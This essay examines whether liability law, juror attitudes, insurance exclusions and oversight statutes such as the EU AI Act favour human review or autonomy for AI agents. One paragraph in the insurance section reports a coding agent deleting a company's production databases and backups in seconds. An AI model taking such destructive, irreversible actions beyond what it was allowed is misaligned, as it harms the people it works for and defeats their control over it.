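Most of the scheme has yet to start. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that the rules on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May, while much of the rest awaited further regulations. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

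### How jurors judge someone who overrides an AI

Under a reasonable-care standard, liability depends on what judges and jurors find reasonable. Most experiments on these judgments come from medicine, where the AI advises and a professional decides.

Some legal scholars expected the law to discourage doctors from following AI. They argued, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the law protects doctors who follow standard care, so the "safest" use of AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by giving each of 2,000 US adults a story about a physician treating ovarian cancer. In every version, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and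 the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with new samples from the United States and Germany. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
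|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants judged a physician who overrode the AI to give the ordinary dose slightly more harshly than one who followed its advice to give an unusual dose. By 2023 that difference had disappeared, but participants still judged physicians more harshly for departing from both the AI and standard practice. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, and found the same pattern, with ratings of 5.31 for rejecting standard advice and 6.03 for accepting it. The American ratings seem to have changed considerably in three years,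 though the two surveys worded the question differently, which may explain part of the change.

Research on radiologists has had similar results. A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical malpractice case. Participants found a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said the radiologist could be worse off than if there had been no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

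A 2026 follow-up varied only the radiologist's routine. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of mock jurors found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second look reduced the blame even though it changed nothing for the patient. This is a milder version of the sign-off defence, although jurors may be right that someone who looks twice is usually more careful. The study can't predict real outcomes, as AJMC (2026) notes, and it is not known whether a second look would help if the AI itself missed the bleed.

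These results suggest that a reviewer protects herself by documenting an extra check, and by agreeing with the AI unless standard practice supports disagreeing. The second habit weakens supervision, because a reviewer who is reluctant to disagree adds little. Nobody in these studies judged an AI that acted without a professional, so the studies can't show whether a hospital or a bill-payment company would do better in court with a reviewer than without one.

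Juries could also reinforce an early choice. Tobia and colleagues found that people's sense of what most physicians would do followed the same pattern as their sense of what was reasonable, and predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Similarly, a firm without a human approver may look careless if nearly every other firm has one, even if its agent makes fewer mistakes. Where most firms run agents unattended, an employee who wrongly stops a payment may find that decision harder to defend.

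### Who takes the blame

The reviewer may be blamed for a failure she had no real chance of preventing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of an EPIC summary of Elish's work. Elish based the idea on accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The approver who handles two hundred payments a day is an obvious candidate for this kind of blame, since her name is on every payment.

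Some professionals already expect to be blamed for a machine's mistakes. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

A serious reply is that naming a responsible person keeps a firm answerable. Someone whose reputation depends on the result has a reason to ask for more time, better information and the power to refuse. After an accident, investigators have somebody to question, and the firm can't blame the decision on a chain of vendors and settings. This argument is strongest for a senior manager who decides how the agent operates and can shut it down. It is much weaker for a clerk who can't slow the pace of work, and naming her may help the firm by making a bad system look like one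 employee's mistake.

The problem is less severe for employees because employers generally have to pay for their staff's negligence, though an employee can still lose her job or professional licence. The financial danger is greater for people outside the firm, such as an independent contractor or the customer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website, which in effect made the customer the reviewer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A company could revive the argument if its software asks customers to approve an agent's purchases, especially if it keeps a signed mandate to use in a dispute.

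California's law holds a company accountable for the AI it used, whether or not a person approved the transaction. The British law goes further and relieves the person in the driver's seat of blame for driving they didn't do, though someone who misses a request to take over can again be blamed for the system's failure.

### How long each rule might last

The European directive is probably the hardest of these rules to change. Member states can't adopt stricter or looser versions, so changing it requires a new EU agreement. The directive it replaces dates from 1985, and the Commission doesn't have to evaluate the new one until December 2030. The lack of EU rules on fault-based claims could also last, since governments that couldn't agree on a proposal in 2025 may not agree later. But the directive doesn't firmly lock in either human supervision or full autonomy, because the provider owes the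 same compensation whether or not a person approved the agent's action.

Britain's Act is more likely to protect one arrangement, in which the person in the seat doesn't bear full responsibility for the driving. Courts must read later statutes as subject to the user-in-charge rules unless Parliament clearly intends otherwise. Ministers can change by regulation how older traffic laws apply to the user-in-charge, so details are easy to correct, but returning full responsibility to that person would probably need a new Act. By then, carmakers would have sold vehicles by promising owners that they needn't watch the road.

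Another bill could repeal AB 316, which is a single section of California's code. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect less than three months later, so the state can act quickly. Repeal still seems unlikely, because a legislator would have to argue publicly that companies should be able to blame their software.

*Moffatt* has little weight as a precedent, since a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind the courts. Hedley (2024), on an academic mailing list about the law of obligations, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Its result may still last, because the tribunal applied an ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation that Canadian courts already used, and a higher court could reach the same result without mentioning it. Jurors' attitudes seem less stable, judging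 by the change in the American ratings between 2020 and 2023.

For a company's back office, the most important liability terms may be in its contracts. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the European directive gives the company no claim against the provider, and AB 316 removes one defence without deciding who should bear the loss. The parties can settle that themselves, for instance with an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A provider might promise to cover only payments that a person approved, or only those within its recommended limits. Either clause would work like a private liability rule. A company that disliked the clause could ask for a different one at renewal, but it would be harder to avoid if every large provider used the same wording.

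## Do insurance terms push towards supervision or autonomy?

A provider that promises to cover only payments a person approved acts much like an insurer, and insurers can set such conditions for thousands of firms at once. They influence how firms use agents through the losses they exclude, the conditions they attach to covering other losses, and the premiums they charge.

Suppose a firm's bill-paying agent has a 2% chance each year of falling for a $5 million fraud, a loss the firm could not survive. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. A careful reviewer who costs $40,000 a year would halve it, so she is worth hiring. If an insurer charged each firm its expected loss, the firm would have a reason to hire her, since it would pay $100,000 without her and $90,000 with her, including her salary. But if the insurer charged every firm $75,000, whether or not anyone checked payments, the firm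 would save $40,000 a year by letting her go.

Suppose the agent improves, so that the yearly chance of the fraud is 0.5% without the reviewer and 0.25% with her. She now saves the firm an expected $12,500 a year but still costs $40,000. If insurers cover only payments that a person approved, the firm has to keep her to stay insured, or replace her with someone cheaper who approves everything without checking.

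### The end of "silent AI"

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for losses involving AI much as they paid for any others. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". He compares it to "silent cyber" some twenty years ago, when insurers realised their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and a separate market for cyber insurance. With AI, insurers also worry that one fault could cause thousands of identical claims at once.

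In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. Both apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly enough to include any agent built on a language model.

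These forms don't reward supervision. The insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even if AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose an agent drafts a faulty maintenance schedule for a lift, an engineer signs it, and a passenger is hurt as a result. The insurer could refuse to pay whether or not the engineer had signed. An uninsured building owner has good reason to pay for a competent engineer if she prevents more harm than she costs, but that reason is weaker if a large claim would bankrupt the owner, who then wouldn't pay it in full.

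It isn't clear how many insurers use the forms. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the specialist insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, but his company sells cover for the losses the forms exclude. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, didn't know the number in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lam argues that exclusions keep insurance available, because underwriters who can't exclude a new risk may turn the customer away.

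The ISO forms matter little to a bill-payment company, whose mistakes cost customers money rather than injuring them or damaging their property. Claims for such losses usually fall under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. Some exclusions there are even broader, such as the insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for E&O and two kinds of management insurance, which removes cover for any use, development or deployment of AI.

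*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Lloyd's insurance market in London, includes a specimen clause with broad exclusions. It excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot, which would apply to Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. It also excludes claims over a firm's failure to detect content that others made with AI. A company that used no AI could therefore lose its cover if an AI-generated invoice fooled its clerk.

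### Decided by AI, or informed by it

An insurance exclusion for AI decisions encourages a firm to keep a human decision-maker only if her involvement preserves the cover. The consultant's guide by Efros contrasts two wordings. If a policy excludes decisions made solely by AI, a firm keeps its cover when a clerk reads the agent's proposal and makes the decision herself. If the policy excludes decisions "substantially informed by" AI, the firm loses its cover even when the clerk decides, because the proposal informed her decision. The guide advises firms to push for the first wording, but doesn't establish how common either is.

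Some insurance policies seem to push towards supervision and others towards autonomy. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), lawyers who represent policyholders, quote an exclusion in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, which would apply even if a human made the decision. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, describes exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems", which might not apply if a human made the decision. According to WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release that gives no figures, architects and engineers who object to a broad exclusion most often end up with an exception for AI used under human oversight. This compromise is plausible because it lets an insurer keep a customer whose work it already understands.

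The exception for supervised work may also protect weak supervision. An underwriter may agree to cover a person's failure to notice an AI's error, but not a fault in the customer's own software, according to a Lloyd's Market Association report on E&O insurance summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May. On that approach, an uninsurable software failure becomes an ordinary human error if a reviewer misses it. It is unknown whether a court would accept this if the reviewer had never looked, because no leading case has yet tested the new exclusions.

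Cyber insurance has a different problem because many policies assume an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). There was no intruder, because the agent used valid credentials. The article concludes that more autonomy makes a loss less likely to count as an insured event. But there would also have been no intruder if an employee had approved the deletion, so this gap gives a firm no particular reason to add an approver, who would help only by stopping the deletion.

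### What underwriters ask about

Francis-Pike and her colleagues report that E&O underwriters have begun to send questionnaires about acceptable uses of AI, staff training and human-in-the-loop procedures, and that firms with strong controls will probably get better terms. Hopkins suggests asking who will check the output and what their qualifications are. Asking about qualifications is useful because a firm that employs an untrained person to click "approve" would have to say so or mislead its insurer.

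Written answers are still weak evidence. The press release on design firms recommends a two-page internal policy as support in negotiations, but a firm can write one without changing how anyone works. Records of how often reviewers correct or reject an agent's proposals would be better evidence, as would results from Hsu and colleagues' test with planted errors. An insurer that based its price on those results would reward careful review, and would have grounds to stop rewarding review that no longer caught errors.

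Specialist insurers have less reason to require human supervision. Testudo, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's market, covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but not companies that develop or customise AI models. Its policy covers customers' financial losses from AI errors, injuries, property damage, libel and the accidental disclosure of data. Big I reports that the policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits", so Testudo may not find out whether a policyholder's reviewers do their job.

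Armilla, another specialist, covers failures of the AI itself, such as poor performance and false outputs. Munich Re and AXA XL also sell targeted cover of this kind, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, told TPI Media Group that "the whole intent" of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight. An insurer who takes that view has reason to test the agent and base the price on the results. Such pricing would favour autonomy if firms with good agents paid the same premium with or without a reviewer, as with the flat $75,000 premium above.

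Specialist cover is still small. According to AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents, Armilla's limit per customer is $25 million or more and Testudo's is $9.25 million. It adds that Beazley and QBE cap AI-related payments under their cyber policies at about 10% of the total limit. Under that cap, a firm with $5 million of cyber cover would have about $500,000 for a loss caused by AI, however carefully it supervised its agents.

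### When claims favour the machine

Insurers' best evidence on autonomy comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers (Waymo 2024). Swiss Re's figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, compared crashes instead of claims in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police.

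| Comparison | Driverless miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims (Waymo) | 25.3 million | 78 | 9 |
| Bodily injury claims (Waymo) | 25.3 million | 26 | 2 |
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | About 50 million | About 200 | 64 |

The expected number of crashes is based on the institute's finding that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The 2026 study is the more independent of the two, although it also relies on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

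Neither study compares a driverless Waymo with the same car supervised by an attentive person. The institute found 25 police-reportable crashes during supervised operation but calculated no rate for them. The results are strong evidence that Waymo's system drives more safely than people do, but they don't show whether a human supervisor would make it even safer, or how well unattended agents pay bills.

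Lower crash rates may also take a while to reduce premiums. NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, notes that traditional car underwriting is based on how people drive. It wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC's *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to the US Senate, raises doubts about whether the industry's own data are complete and reliable.

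Claims could also become rarer but more expensive. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warned that lower injury rates might not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts, because juries can award very large sums. By the Swiss Re count, the average injury claim against Waymo would have to cost 13 times as much as one against a human driver to offset the difference in the number of claims. Ordinary injuries are unlikely to cost that much more, but with only two claims, one enormous verdict could raise the average that far.

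Some insurers are already willing to cover driverless fleets. Allianz Partners is developing fleet and liability insurance for Waymo's planned service in Germany (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). If claims there stay low, insurers could eventually charge more to cover a human driver than a driverless car, which would make it expensive for a taxi company to return to human drivers.

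### Yearly policies and missing claims

Business policies usually renew every year, so insurers can change their terms much faster than a legislature can change a law. Dubose and Van Houten note that policyholders can also ask insurers to remove or revise unfavourable terms at renewal, though the outcome may depend on how important their business is to the insurer. Competition gives insurers a reason to agree. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions quickly, but thinks some will cover the risk for an extra premium. Some British insurers are already adding explicit cover for AI while American ones focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

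The history of cyber insurance also suggests that an excluded risk needn't stay uninsured. A separate market followed the cyber exclusions and was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, by Munich Re's estimate. But it took about a decade of claims to settle what the early cyber policies meant, and firms now choosing between supervision and autonomy have to decide before the meaning of the AI wordings is settled.

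The stronger argument for lock-in is that insurers set prices largely from past claims, and a practice they refuse to cover produces no claims for them to study. Suppose an insurer still believes the improved agent has a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million fraud, when the true chance is 0.5%. If it covered 200 firms with unattended agents for three years, it would expect about twelve such frauds and see about three, which would be enough to show that its estimate was probably too high. If it covers only supervised firms, it gets none of this evidence and has no reason to drop the exclusion when policies come up for renewal.

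Missing claims data could entrench autonomy in the same way. Suppose insurers covered agents only if they ran unattended within tested software limits, because the insurers believed that people who interfere cause mistakes. Insurers would then have no data on whether careful reviewers might have stopped the frauds that the limits missed.

A large company can break this circle by bearing the early losses itself and then showing insurers the results. It can do this through a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure its own risks. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* recommends considering captives for AI risks that commercial insurers exclude. A captive for unattended agents would build up the claims record that outside insurers lack, but it would be of little use to a firm that couldn't survive a single $5 million fraud. Such a firm has to wait for other companies' evidence,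 and companies that paid to gather it may not want to share it with competitors.

Contracts can make an insurer's terms last longer than the policy. Gallagher warns that the coverage gap left by CG 40 47 can affect whether a construction company complies with its contracts and can bid for work, since project owners and public bodies check a contractor's insurance. If these clients began to require cover available only for supervised agents, a contractor would need to keep its reviewers to qualify, even after an insurer offered to cover unsupervised agents. The contractor could change its policy at the next renewal, but it would have to wait for its clients to change their requirements.

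## Could laws that require human oversight fix supervision in place?

A statute that requires a human overseer stays in force until a legislature changes it, whereas an insurer can drop a condition when a policy comes up for renewal. The EU AI Act is the broadest such statute. Its main oversight rule requires a person who can step in, which is much less demanding than requiring a person to approve every action.

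### What an overseer must be able to do

The rule covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness or identifying people from a distance. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that need outside safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. An agent that pays supplier invoices falls into neither group, so this rule does not stop its owner from running it unattended.

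Article 14 sets out how providers must design the systems that do qualify, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording after this year's amendment. For example, a recruiter who oversees software that ranks applicants must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, notice when it misbehaves, and interpret its rankings correctly. She must also be able to ignore or reverse any ranking and bring the software to a stop in a safe state. The provider has to help her "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", depending on the system's risks and level of autonomy.

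A recruiter who monitors an AI system's rankings and can halt them may satisfy Article 14 without approving any, so the Act seems to accept monitoring with the power to intervene for most high-risk systems. A regulator could reasonably ask for more when an action is irreversible. But the article sets no minimum time per case, no limit on a reviewer's workload and no minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. Nominal oversight could pass unless regulators strictly interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

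Article 14 requires approval before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users, are exempt where EU or national law treats this rule as disproportionate. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. It also says that an automatic record of both checks in the system's logs could be enough, although the logs would look much the same if both people had approved the match without checking it carefully.

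According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Otherwise it can organise the work as it likes. The logs could make the oversight duty easier to enforce, because an inspector who found that one employee had approved 40,000 rankings without changing any could ask how she reviewed them. Many firms aren't ready to answer that question, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

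### The older rule on automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further than the AI Act for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it is based solely on automated processing. A firm can still automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can put their side of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

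A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each decision with a reflexive click. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might cover a ranking of job applicants that recruiters always follow, even if the software's controls satisfied Article 14.

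The EU also adopted an earlier version of the rule in its 1995 data protection directive and kept the idea when it replaced that directive in 2016. A requirement for human involvement in serious decisions has lasted three decades, while the software it governs has improved enormously. This is evidence that such rules persist, but people may still want the protection, in which case the rules aren't locked in.

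### Systems that arrive before the deadline

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules start only after it confirmed that standards were available, with a final deadline in case they weren't. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

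Under the final text of Article 111(2), operators of systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless the design changes significantly afterward. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) confirms that "operator" includes the deployer as well as the provider, so a firm that uses an exempt system is also exempt from the staffing duties in Article 26. The exemption doesn't cover practices the Act bans outright. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for private firms.

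The exemption also attaches to the type and model, so a single early sale exempts every later copy. Suppose a vendor sells recruitment software to one employer in October 2027. The software shows recruiters its top twenty applicants and gives them no way to see or restore the others. In 2029 the vendor sells the unchanged product to 500 more employers, and neither the vendor nor the employers have any duty under Article 14 or 26. A rival that launches in January 2028 has to build in oversight controls, document them and have the system assessed for conformity.

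In 2030 the first vendor considers adding a screen that lets recruiters restore rejected applicants. The screen would cost €50,000 and bring in €150,000 of extra business. But if the change counts as significant, the vendor must also meet all the high-risk requirements, at a cost of €300,000. It would lose €200,000 by adding the screen, so it doesn't add it. The exemption would have locked in a system with little human oversight, even though the vendor, its customers and the applicants might all have preferred the new screen.

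It's hard to predict whether the screen would count as a "significant change". The Act's preamble treats that term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines partly as a change the provider didn't foresee in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had such an assessment. Regulators could remove much of the problem by announcing that a change made only to strengthen oversight doesn't end the exemption.

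Politicians saw the wider risk before they adopted the text. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the timetable rewarded companies for launching their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provide more time.

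The exemption for unchanged designs will probably matter less for agents than for simpler software. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and if the new model changes how the agent behaves, it would be difficult to call the design unchanged. A credit-scoring formula or a ranking tool can stay the same for a decade. But Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exemption, so a rejected applicant could still bring a claim against a firm that uses an old ranking tool.

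### From a legal duty to a fixed routine

For systems the Act does cover, somebody has to turn "effectively overseen" into particular screens, buttons and procedures. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on human oversight, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, regulators assume it complies (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider with a different design has to show that its own approach complies.

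If the standard described an approval screen with a named reviewer and a time-stamped log, software makers would build that screen, auditors would look for it, and training companies would teach it. If experience later showed that thoroughly checking one decision in fifty caught more errors than glancing at all of them, a provider could lawfully switch, but it would have to persuade auditors and customers who had learned to expect the screen. A standard could also entrench weak supervision. If it accepted a stop button and a monthly look at the logs, a provider that offered closer review would have costs that its certified competitors avoided.

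The human oversight standard appears to be behind the others. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Transparency and human oversight now have their own part, which Serbia's standards institute registered as a new project in March (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). Its contents can therefore probably still be influenced, though outsiders may find the work hard to follow. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

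Certification can also make a design expensive to change. A provider that removes an approval step from a certified product may have made a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. But a change counts as substantial only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment. A provider whose first assessment covered two levels of supervision could probably move between them later at little cost.

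### Who can change the rule

The Act requires regular reviews of its own rules. Under Article 112, the Commission must check every year whether the Annex III list needs amending. It must also review the list's headings by 2 August 2028 and report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then repeat both every four years, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. The 2029 report will come less than two years after the first oversight duties begin. It will probably contain much about compliance costs and little about whether overseers prevented harm.

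Changing the oversight duty takes a new law, because the Commission has no delegated power to rewrite Article 14. The Commission adopts delegated acts alone, though Parliament or the member states can veto them, normally within three months. It can adopt one to add a use to the list in Annex III, or to remove a use that no longer poses significant risks. But removing a use also exempts it from the rules on data quality, documentation and accuracy. An official who thought human review of a task had become pointless but still wanted the software tested would therefore need the full legislative procedure.

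The European Union's amendment gives the Commission more flexibility over the rules for products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the Act, including Article 14, can apply less fully. It must also add requirements for AI in machinery to the machinery regulation, through delegated acts that should apply by 2 August 2028. Oversight rules for a factory robot may therefore become easier to update than those for hiring software.

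New legislation can pass quickly. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal about eight months later, on 24 July 2026. It also weakened a related duty before regulators had much experience of enforcing it. Firms once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now only have to take measures to support it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, calls this a change from "a duty of result to a duty of effort". So far, European lawmakers have found it easier to postpone and soften duties than to keep them fixed. That may change once firms have paid to comply, because they would gain little from a repeal that let new competitors avoid the same expense.

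### Narrower laws in American states

Some American states require a human to make or approve particular decisions, and these laws can be stricter than the European law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that judgment after considering the patient's own records and circumstances. An Illinois law from August 2025 prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI produces.

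These laws would be harder to satisfy with a stop button, because a person has to take part in each decision. They may also be harder to repeal, because each reserves work for a licensed profession that is organised and has a direct interest in keeping it. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, sponsored SB 1120. Its members had a good reason to support it, since wrongly refusing treatment can badly harm patients, but they would be well placed to resist changes to the law even if software came to make fewer mistakes than the reviewers.

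Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI took a lighter approach. As enacted, it let people appeal adverse decisions about matters such as a job or a loan, with human review if technically feasible. The governor asked for revisions when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Like the European delay, this suggests that a broad mandate is most vulnerable before anyone has to comply with it.

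### Does a required reviewer improve decisions?

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective interventions. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that mandatory human oversight is itself ineffective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies be required to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works before they use it.

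A reviewer who reduces errors now can add to them once the software improves. Suppose software gets 10 decisions in every 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also overturns 3% of the correct decisions. She fixes 6 and spoils 2.7, which leaves 6.7 errors. If the software improves to 2 errors in 100 and she works as before, she fixes 1.2 and spoils 2.9. That leaves 3.7 errors, nearly twice as many as the software would have made alone. With these figures, she stops helping once the software's error rate falls below about 4.8%. The threshold would be lower if the errors she catches did more damage than the ones she causes.

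*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On decision tasks, which most resemble legal oversight, the combination did worse than the better of the two. The AI systems tested are now old, so the average is weak evidence about today's agents, but the pattern implies that human review will add less accuracy as AI overtakes its reviewers.

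Later studies of doctors fit this. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians difficult cases to manage. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using ordinary references. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so there was no clear sign that adding a physician helped, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or loss.

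Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the overseer's task in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model, and half of the physicians got advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Physicians who got sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the planted errors scored 73.3%. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The study is small, but it is discouraging for Article 14, which relies on overseers who remain "aware" of automation bias.

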